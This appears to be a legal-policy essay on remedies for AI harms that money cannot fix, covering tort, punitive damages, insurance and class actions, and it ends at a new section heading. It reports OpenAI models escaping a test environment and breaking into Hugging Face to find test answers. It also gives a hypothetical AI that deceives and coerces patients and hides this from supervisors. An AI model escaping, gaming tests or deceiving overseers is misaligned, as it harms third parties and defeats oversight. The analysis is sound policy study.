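# Remedies for AI safety failures that money cannot compensate

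## What courts can order, and three kinds of AI harm

A remedy is what a court or other authority orders once a claimant has proved a legal wrong, or shown that one is coming. The usual remedy is money. When a product injures someone, its maker pays a sum meant to make up for the loss, and the prospect of paying gives other makers a reason to take care. The same law applies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). But some of the harm that people fear from AI would be permanent, or would cost more than any company owns, or would be spread so thinly over so many people that nobody would bother to sue. Money does little about such harm. Courts and legislatures have used other remedies for decades against polluters, monopolists and makers of dangerous goods. They can order a company to stop what it is doing, to do what it promised, to sell part of itself, to take a product off the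 market, or to publish what it knows about the risks.

### What each remedy demands, and when

Most claims for injury arise under tort law, the part of the law that lets people sue over civil wrongs such as carelessness. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists three remedies for a tort: compensatory damages, punitive damages and injunctions. Compensatory damages are money that the wrongdoer pays the injured party for a loss, such as a hospital bill or a wrecked server. Punitive damages are a further sum that a court adds to punish and deter. Both come after the harm, so they can prevent harm only if a company expects to have to pay them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) relies on that expectation for much of its case for using tort law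 on the companies that train the most capable models.

An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or, less often, to do something. A court can issue one before anyone is hurt, and a preliminary injunction can restrain a company while the case is pending. Judges grant an injunction only on proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that damages could not adequately compensate for.

Someone who breaks a contract normally pays damages, but a court can instead order specific performance, which requires them to do what they promised. Suppose a developer agreed with a business partner to let outside experts test every new model, then skipped the tests. Damages would cover the partner's losses from the breach, which might be zero. Specific performance would require the developer to have the model tested. A court orders this after a breach, but it may do so before any harm occurs.

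Structural remedies change who owns or controls a business, or how it is divided, and are used mostly in antitrust law. A court orders one after finding fault with past conduct, but the aim is to prevent future harm. A company that no longer owns the means of doing harm, or no longer profits from it, needs less supervision than one ordered to change its behavior. Mandated disclosure is much less demanding. It is a legal duty to publish or report information about risks, incidents or safety practices, and legislatures generally impose it in advance on a whole industry. Disclosure doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it gives customers, regulators and possible claimants the facts they need to act, sometimes before an accident and sometimes only after one.

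Van der Merwe and his co-authors distinguish legal responses by when they apply. A legislature can require safety practices beforehand, a regulator can fine a company for ignoring the requirements even if nobody has been harmed, and a court can award damages once somebody has. If they had to choose between regulation and tort law for advanced AI, they would probably choose regulation. But they see real advantages in tort law, because judges can adapt it case by case as the technology changes and because an industry finds many scattered courts harder to capture than one agency.

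### A price or a veto

The choice between money and an order rests on a distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). The law first decides whose interest prevails when two conflict, as when a factory owner wants to pollute and the neighbours want clean air. The paper calls this decision an entitlement. The law then decides how to protect the winner.

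Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can veto the sale. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price the state sets, even if the holder would have demanded more. Calabresi and Melamed add a third possibility, inalienability, where the law forbids the sale even when both buyer and seller are willing. All three can apply to the same home. Its owner may turn down any private buyer (a property rule), must give it up at an official price when the government wants the land for a road (a liability rule), and cannot make a binding sale while drunk (inalienability).

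Courts enforce a veto with an injunction and a price with damages. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a blog's short guide to the article, gives the usual teaching that a veto is better when the thing is hard to value in advance and the parties can bargain at low cost, while a price is better when the value is clearer and bargaining is expensive. Economists of law have since questioned this. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles dispute that the veto is more efficient even when bargaining costs are low.

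AI harm does not fit well with the usual teaching on when the law should give people a veto over a harm and when it should set a price for it. A human life has no agreed price, which favours a veto. But a widely used model could hurt any of millions of people, and no developer could negotiate with each of them before release, which favours a price. One solution is to let a public body hold the veto on everyone's behalf, and many AI proposals essentially do this.

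In the best-known case on this choice, seven neighbours of a large cement plant near Albany, New York, sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial court found a nuisance, an unreasonable interference with their use of their land. New York precedent called for an injunction. The state's highest court had earlier enjoined a pulp mill that cost more than a million dollars to protect one farmer downstream whose loss was small. The same rule would have closed the cement plant at once, although it represented an investment of more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial court had put the neighbours' total permanent loss at $185,000, about 0.4 per cent of that investment.

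In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), Judge Bergan wrote for four of the five judges who took part. They told the lower court to grant an injunction and lift it once the company paid permanent damages, which meant the company could pay to keep polluting. The payment would buy a "servitude on the land", a lasting burden that also binds later owners, so neither the neighbours nor anyone who bought from them could sue again over the same pollution.

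Bergan considered giving the company 18 months to clean up or shut down. He rejected this because better dust control depended on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not speed up, and because the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. With the power to close a $45 million plant, the plaintiffs could have demanded far more than $185,000.

Judge Jasen, dissenting, wanted the 18-month deadline. He wrote that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong", and that once the company had paid, it would have no incentive to reduce the dust. Bergan, however, expected the risk of paying damages to spur cement makers to look for better methods. Bergan's argument fits owners who have not yet built a plant or been sued, since they may well spend money to avoid such a bill. Jasen's fits Atlantic Cement, which, having paid once for all future dust, would save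 nothing in damages to these neighbours by emitting less of it.

The sum covered only the property of seven claimants, although Jasen cited congressional evidence linking air pollution to lung cancer, emphysema and asthma in the general public. Bergan did not deny that the plant might hurt other people, but he answered that only these neighbours had sued and that public health agencies could still seek their own relief in a proper court.

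### Who can sue

The remedy often depends on who brings the case. An injured person can sue, or the family can if the person has died. When many people have suffered the same wrong, one or a few of them can bring a class action on behalf of all. The attorney general of an American state, its chief legal officer, can sue to protect the public without having lost anything personally, for example to end a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares). Regulators have whatever powers a statute gives them; some can issue orders themselves and others must go to court. Private claimants mostly want compensation for their own loss and may settle for money at any point, while an official can hold out for an order that also protects people outside the case.

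### Three test cases

Lawmakers tend to sort AI harms by subject. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses six headings, including psychological harms and security threats. Sorting by subject helps in drafting a statute but is little help in choosing a remedy. A computer break-in and an engineered pandemic are both security threats, but money can compensate for far more of the harm from the break-in. The cases that follow differ in how much of the harm a payment could repair.

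**A death linked to a chatbot.** Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. They say it validated his self-destructive thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They blame deliberate design choices in the model GPT-4o, including a lasting memory of personal details and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

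In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the suit with eleven others as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), although the Raines opposed this, and froze most of the proceedings until a trial judge was assigned. The families keep their separate claims, unlike in a class action, but one judge manages them all. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit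 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described relatives still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The families may not need new law to win. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that ordinary tort rules can handle chatbot cases, because a court can ask whether the company acted reasonably or the design was defective without seeing how the model works inside. If the Raines prove their case, OpenAI can afford to pay for one death. Damages could compensate the parents for the loss of their son, so far as a jury can put a figure on it, and 33 awards together might make a safer design the cheaper option. But damages would not bring Adam back or force OpenAI to change anything, because a company can pay and carry on, as Atlantic Cement did. The Raines have asked for both damages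 for their son's death and an injunction to compel safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

**Agents that break into other people's computers.** Hugging Face runs an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, with some of their usual refusals turned down, when the models got out of a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. The models also used four accounts on four other services.

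Several headlines called the agent rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagreed, saying the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. That reading helps a claimant, because companies often escape liability by pointing to an outsider who misused their product, and here there was no outsider. Two years earlier, van der Merwe et al. had imagined a similar case, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

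Money can compensate for much of this harm. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and hired forensic specialists, and it can document those costs. But the intruder had also seen some internal datasets, and no payment can make that information secret again. The other victims are in a weaker position. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about misconduct by its models and was still looking for more. Some had only unwanted posts to clean up, a loss too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Many had little way of knowing whom to sue for damages until OpenAI notified them.

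**A catastrophe.** In this hypothetical case, someone uses an AI model to help engineer a disease that spreads around the world, or AI systems permanently escape human control, so that nobody can correct them or switch them off. Damages cannot match a harm this large. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that courts sometimes cap liability for enormous losses as unfair, and that even without a cap a company can pay no more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's worth (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof). The people killed could not collect damages, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no working court to award them. A liability rule would in effect let a developer take the risk in return for a debt that nobody could later enforce.

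Making a developer pay in full for a small escape, such as the one at Hugging Face, still gives it a reason to fix the weakness that might one day allow a large one. But the people a pandemic would kill never agreed to give up their safety for any amount of money, and the law can protect them only with an order or rule that takes effect before the release.

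## Irreversible harm and the limits of what a company can pay

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money on precautions until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of expected damages. Expected damages are the size of the award multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of paying $50 million counts as $500,000. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, a law professor, gives driving as an example. Drivers who must pay for anyone they injure have a reason to keep to the speed limit and stay off their phones.

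Liability works only under certain conditions. The company needs a rough idea of the risk it is running. After the harm, somebody must be alive to sue, know whom to sue, and have lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, which rules out harm spread thinly over many victims. A court must still be working and must estimate the loss fairly accurately, and the company must have enough money to pay.

An ordinary car crash usually meets these conditions, but an AI catastrophe could fail most of them at once. Weil calls harm "practically non-compensable" when it would be impossible to sue over it or collect damages. The term covers even a disaster that kills a million people but leaves the courts open, because the award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any insurance it had.

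The loss is hard to value even when the defendant is rich. American regulators count a death as a loss of roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. Weil says tort awards tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who died. The regulators' figure is flawed too, because it reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying, which is a poor guide to what anyone would accept for certain death. Some losses are also permanent whatever a court awards, since the datasets exposed at Hugging Face, for example, can't be made secret again.

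### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of defendants who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a company spends x on care, and an accident that would do harm h has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the same level, as long as it can pay. But if its assets, a, are smaller than h, it can lose only a, so it minimises x + p(x)a instead. Each extra dollar of care then saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little on care. For the same reason, it takes on too many risky projects and buys too little insurance, since a policy would mostly cover losses it would never have paid itself.

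Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, equivalent to about a million deaths at the value regulators place on a life. The expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm. If a $50 million precaution would halve the risk, it would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million but the developer's by only $5 million, so a developer that considers only money would reject it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $1 trillion.

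Managers don't want to die in a catastrophe either, which gives them some reason for care that is not counted in the arithmetic. Weil answers that their own loss would still be orders of magnitude smaller than the world's. Someone with an even chance of making $100 billion might accept a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything, although that is a terrible bet for humanity.

Weil points out in Noema that once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, gives an example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Even if it must pay for any harm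 it causes, its risk of losing everything is 1 per cent either way, so it has a financial reason to choose the more profitable release.

Ramakrishnan thinks the choice of liability rule matters here. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking care can save it from bankruptcy. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures and give the cost of each programme plus the expected loss from a catastrophe.

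| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one. Under negligence, its choice depends on what the court counts as reasonable care. If the advanced programme is enough, the company will adopt it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, avoiding liability costs $200 million, and the company does better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. So negligence can get more care out of a company that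 couldn't pay, but requiring the ideal level of care may lead the company to choose the lowest. In the $10 trillion example negligence doesn't help, since no developer would spend $50 million to remove an expected loss of $10 million.

### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that damages cannot work after a catastrophe, and proposes collecting the money earlier, after smaller accidents that the company can afford to pay for. Under his plan, first set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), if the way an accident happened suggested that it could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked.

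Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines a company that has an AI system recruit patients for the trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The court would divide the expected harm from that risk, $2 billion, among the patients as punitive damages of $20 million each.

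Not every accident is equally good evidence of a catastrophic risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), he gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time of training or deployment. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages and CT is the total expected harm that could be paid for, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how much precautions that reduce the chance of the plaintiff's injury also reduce the chance of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, EP is 1; if they cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the harms that could be paid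 for. The award is therefore much larger for an accident that shares its causes with a catastrophe than for one that merely involves the same product.

In the example of the $100 billion developer, N is $1 billion. If the model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a revealing smaller accident, punitive damages must be $10 billion per accident for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion. The developer could pay that award, and the $50 million precaution becomes worthwhile, because halving the risk of catastrophe halves the award and saves the developer $500 million in expectation. But if the chance of a smaller accident were below 1 in 100, the necessary award would exceed the developer's $100 billion in assets, and it would be judgment-proof again. In general, if the catastrophe would cost 100 times the company's assets, as it would here, the plan works only if near misses are at least 100 times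 as likely as the catastrophe, and the same holds for any other ratio.

Weil's drug-trial figures leave out the chance of the smaller accident. He awards $2 billion, the full expected harm, when the accident happens, but that is enough only if some such accident was nearly certain. If the chance was 1 in 10, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. His formula avoids this problem if CT means the harm expected beforehand. But he then suggests measuring CT by the harm the system has actually done, which brings the problem back.

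### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

American courts would resist awards of this size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a punitive award against an insurance company that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim over a car accident. The award was $145 million, on top of $1 million in compensatory damages, according to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a later commentary. The Court threw out the punitive award, reasoning that a defendant must have fair notice of what conduct the state will punish and how severe the penalty may be. It declined to set a rigid limit, but said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy constitutional due process.

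The punitive award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensatory damages. If the smaller accident in the $10 trillion example also did $10 million of harm, its $10 billion award would be 1,000 times the compensatory damages. Under a nine-to-one limit, the court could add only $90 million. This would weaken deterrence and the incentive that Weil cares about most. A developer that halved its risk of catastrophe would still face the same $90 million, because the limit would set the award.

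The Court's wording leaves some room for argument because it compares punitive damages with the "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff". A patient who nearly died could argue that the potential harm was the loss of a life. But the potential harm in Weil's calculation falls mostly on people who are not plaintiffs, and a death valued at $10 million would support at most $90 million in punitive damages at a ratio of nine to one. Three justices dissented. According to the Federalist Society, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought that due process put no limit on the size of such awards, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the Court was intruding on the states.

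Existing state law also reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Weil would drop this requirement. He told Filan that the economists Polinsky and Shavell had argued decades earlier for basing punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer escapes paying, without requiring malice, and that courts had not followed them. He doesn't expect courts to follow him either. He puts more hope in legislation, since a state can change its tort law by statute, which would give companies the fair notice that the Supreme Court wants. Nobody knows whether the Court would accept such a statute, though a clear one would be much easier to defend than an unexpected jury award.

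Ramakrishnan thinks recklessness may be easier to prove than Weil supposes. He argues that a developer would risk punitive damages under existing law if it released a model knowing that it couldn't predict or prevent dangerous behaviour. Proving this would satisfy the malice requirement, but the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would still apply.

### Would near misses come first?

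Cristian Trout raises further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Accidents closely connected with a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the connection inconsistently. The awards might then give a developer such an unclear signal that it would rather hire better lawyers than improve its safety.

Weil concedes that his plan fails if developers can be confident that no warning will come before a catastrophe. He expects warnings, because a flawed system may pursue a narrow goal without trying to avoid detection, or may attempt something ambitious before it can succeed. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support, since the harm was limited and somebody noticed it. But that doesn't show that a system able to cause a catastrophe would first fail visibly, and a more capable system might be better at hiding.

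Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. When readers of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* asked about this, Weil agreed that it could happen. His formula therefore gives great weight to how strongly a particular injury correlates with the catastrophe, and the plaintiff gets little if the correlation is weak. This answers the objection in principle, but the jury would have to estimate a quantity that no AI researcher can yet measure well. Weil suggests that specialists test whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and, if it could, how likely it would be to do so.

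Weil replies that inconsistent juries needn't be accurate in each case as long as they don't lean one way on average. He adds that any regulator who decides how strict to be must also estimate the risk, and must do so before anyone has seen the system fail. The second point is fair, but the first overlooks the limit on what a company can pay. Experts disagree enormously about AI risk. In the $10 trillion example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would award $100 million, one that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 100 would award $1 trillion, most of which would go unpaid. Because a company can't pay more than its assets, awards that are too high wouldn't fully offset awards that are too low, so even unbiased juries would deter too little.

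### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could then release a model only if it found an insurer willing to write a policy it could afford, or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. This addresses another weakness of damages, which may not deter managers who don't believe in the risk. An insurer that has to pay claims has good reason to be more sceptical than they are about the model's safety, and the developer has to pay the premium up front, whatever its managers believe.

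However, Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure. In his own paper, he assumed that insurance might stretch to $1 trillion, though he would start from a low limit and let companies prove that they could buy more. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected payout on a $10 billion policy is $1 million, so halving the risk should lower a fairly priced premium by about $500,000. That is too little to justify a precaution that costs $50 million. With a $1 trillion policy, the saving would be about $50 million, just enough to pay for the precaution.

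Insurers can monitor safety as well as set prices. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses the American nuclear industry as his model. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers the operators' liability to the public, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the operators. A second insurer, which the utilities own jointly, requires its members to join an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job. Trout expects insurers of AI catastrophes to behave similarly, because they would have too few past accidents to base prices on and would need to study the causes of failure.

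Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays for the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks when the inspections and conditions that insurers impose outweigh this carelessness. Insurers have sometimes cut their prices to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. For frontier AI, he favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet this requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but his conclusion is qualified. He doesn't expect the right kind of insurer to appear unless the government intervenes.

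The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also capped what nuclear operators could owe, required them to buy insurance up to the cap, and left the government to carry the rest of the risk. Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, in which developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap. He argues that a company's wealth already limits its liability, so a cap well above that wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

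A $200 billion cap wouldn't change the decision in the $10 trillion example, because the developer's expected liability would be $20 million and the $50 million precaution would reduce it by only $10 million. Making companies do less may also be the right result when the activity is releasing a model that might kill a million people. Weil rejects the nuclear model, which Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested as a possible guide for AI. He answered that strict regulation can make up for the cap on nuclear liability because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for an AI system of any capability. He thinks the cap makes sense if the main goal is to get victims some money, but little sense if the goal is to prevent the accident.

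A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make other AI firms pay any damages that the firm responsible could not afford. A formula would estimate each firm's risk from factors such as computing power and AI revenue, and riskier firms would owe a larger share. This would give each firm a reason to watch its rivals. If ten firms were each worth $100 billion, victims could draw on $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, but that would still cover only a tenth of a $10 trillion loss.

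### The government as insurer

Trout proposes that the government insure losses that no private insurer could cover. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The government would promise to pay for the disaster and would spend the fees on public purposes such as safety research. In the running example, a fair fee would be $1 billion. If the $50 million precaution halved that fee, the developer would save $500 million, so it would buy the precaution. Unlike damages, the fee is paid in advance, so it encourages precautions even against a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue.

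The approach then depends on setting the fee correctly. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents as a group predicted. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. Developers have a motive to understate the risk, so he would make most of the respondents independent experts and perhaps ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

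He also recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training. That could repeat a fault he finds in the nuclear scheme, where the government set its fee according to a plant's maximum power output and gave operators no reward for running it carefully. Unless the survey distinguished between developers' safeguards, a careful company and a reckless one would pay the same fee for training models of the same size.

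Trout acknowledges that a government is itself judgment-proof against human extinction. For that risk his scheme is in effect a tax, as he more or less says, because no one would be left to receive a payout. Weil told Filan that he liked such taxes for carbon emissions, where every ton does the same damage, but doubted them for AI because nobody can measure beforehand how dangerous a given model is. If officials could measure it, he said, they could simply decide whether to allow the release.

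### Negligence, and rules before release

Ramakrishnan spends most of his article defending negligence against Weil's preference for strict liability. He argues that negligence can cover almost any way a developer might cause harm, including carelessness with a model that the company uses only internally or fails to protect from theft. Product liability law often requires a sale, so it might not cover models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did. He also wants courts to make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a serious crime for a person, such as stealing or urging a user to kill himself, he thinks the jury should be free to find the developer careless without further evidence.

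Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts will ask whether a developer took the usual precautions but not whether it should have built or released the system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, and good case law supports him. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent just for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable, as the developers all argued that they had been careful.

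Even so, he concludes that no liability rule is enough, and that liability can make some things worse. If a company investigates the dangers of its own model, it can use the research to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff can use the same research to show that the company knew about the danger, and may then ask for punitive damages. This can discourage such research, which is especially harmful with AI because developers hold most of the knowledge about what their systems can do. Liability can also favour letting outsiders download a model and run it themselves, which is the riskier way to release it, because the developer then keeps no record of what they do with it and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attackers used.

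A developer that expects a pending lawsuit to cost more than it owns may also take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it will be no worse off if they fail. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position would race even faster towards more powerful systems.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to reduce these problems. Developers who failed to look for harm, or to report it, could owe damages on top of compensation. Directors could be personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators, or if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used. Directors would certainly take notice of personal liability, but they have even less money than their companies. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough. He wants a law that requires developers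 to investigate and reduce their risks, and gives independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before any harm occurs.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2024, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he had changed his mind. He thought that such capabilities were emerging while the understanding of how to control them was still poor.

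Weil has kept to his position, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he would again argue for liability as the central pillar of AI governance. He thinks officials know less than developers and cannot write rules that would make an advanced system safe. That is a serious objection to a detailed rulebook, but a weaker one to a duty to investigate and let outsiders check the results, which doesn't require officials to know the answers beforehand. Weil's own insurance requirement, which he calls a hybrid of liability and regulation, would stop a developer from releasing a model until someone outside the company had examined and accepted the risk. He and Ramakrishnan are closer than their papers' titles suggest on whether someone should be able to block a release, though Weil would give that power to an insurer whose losses stop at the policy limit.

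## Diffuse harm, where no single victim has a case worth bringing

An insurer charges a developer only for the claims it expects people to bring. If an AI system costs ten million people $20 each, nobody will sue over $20, so neither the insurer nor the developer has to worry about the $200 million total. Lawyers call this harm diffuse, but they also use the word when someone with a large loss cannot show which company caused it, or when the damage is to something that no individual owns, such as a fishery or the public's ability to tell a real recording from a fake.

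### Losses too small to sue over

A class action lets one set of lawyers bring millions of small claims together, but getting the money to the victims is harder. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined 149 settlements. Where people had to file a claim, the median settlement drew claims from 9 per cent of those who received a notice. The rate was only about 3 per cent when the notices went out mainly by email. Larger payments didn't noticeably raise the rate. When the staff showed people sample emails, fewer than half understood that the message concerned a settlement or refund.

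Suppose a faulty AI shopping agent overspends by $20 for each of 10 million users. The company settles by emailing them an offer of a full refund if they file a claim. At the FTC's average rates, 300,000 people file, the administrator approves 86 per cent of the claims, and 77 per cent of those who receive a cheque cash it. About 199,000 people get their $20, for a total of $4 million, or 2 per cent of the loss. If a $30 million fix would have prevented the fault, the company saved money by skipping it, unless the lawyers' fees exceeded about $26 million.

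The same company could credit every customer's account without waiting for claims, since it knows who they are and what they bought. It would then pay $200 million, more than the fix would have cost. A fixed fund of $200 million would deter just as well even if most victims never collected, as long as the company couldn't take back any leftover money. So the terms of the settlement matter about as much as the right to bring a class action.

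Companies can often avoid class actions by requiring customers to arbitrate their disputes privately and individually. The Supreme Court let AT&T enforce such a clause in a 2011 case about roughly $30 in sales tax on a mobile phone. An AI company can put the same clause in its terms of use, but it binds only people who accepted the terms. It wouldn't stop a claim by strangers whose computers an AI agent had broken into.

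Federal courts also require every claimant to show a concrete injury. The leading case, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned a credit reporting company that checked people's names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. After one such alert, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

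The Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the 8,185 people suing TransUnion had no right to sue. TransUnion had sent misleading reports to other businesses about 1,853 of them. The remaining 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it during the period in question, and the majority held that an unseen falsehood had not harmed them. Congress had tried to make small claims worthwhile by allowing damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. According to Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority was overriding Congress's judgment that such conduct deserved a remedy. The ruling applies only to federal courts, and state courts may be more generous.

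A language model can create the same situation on a larger scale. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The same model might produce equally damaging falsehoods about thousands of other people if anyone asked about them. Until someone asks, those people are in much the same position as the 6,332.

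Under the majority's reasoning, a substantial and imminent risk of future harm can entitle someone to ask for an injunction, but it can't by itself support a claim for damages. People whose files an AI agent has exposed, but who haven't yet been defrauded, may therefore have a better chance of getting an order to secure the files than of getting damages. Disclosing private information can itself count as a concrete injury, so a damages claim would depend largely on who saw the files and what was in them.

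Lower federal courts also disagree about whether a class seeking damages can include people who weren't injured. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in a case against the laboratory company Labcorp, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without doing so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had written the TransUnion opinion, dissented and would have barred such classes. A bar could be a serious obstacle in AI cases, because finding out which of a chatbot's users followed its bad advice might mean questioning each of them, whereas a billing error shows up in the accounts.

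### When nobody can tell whose product did it

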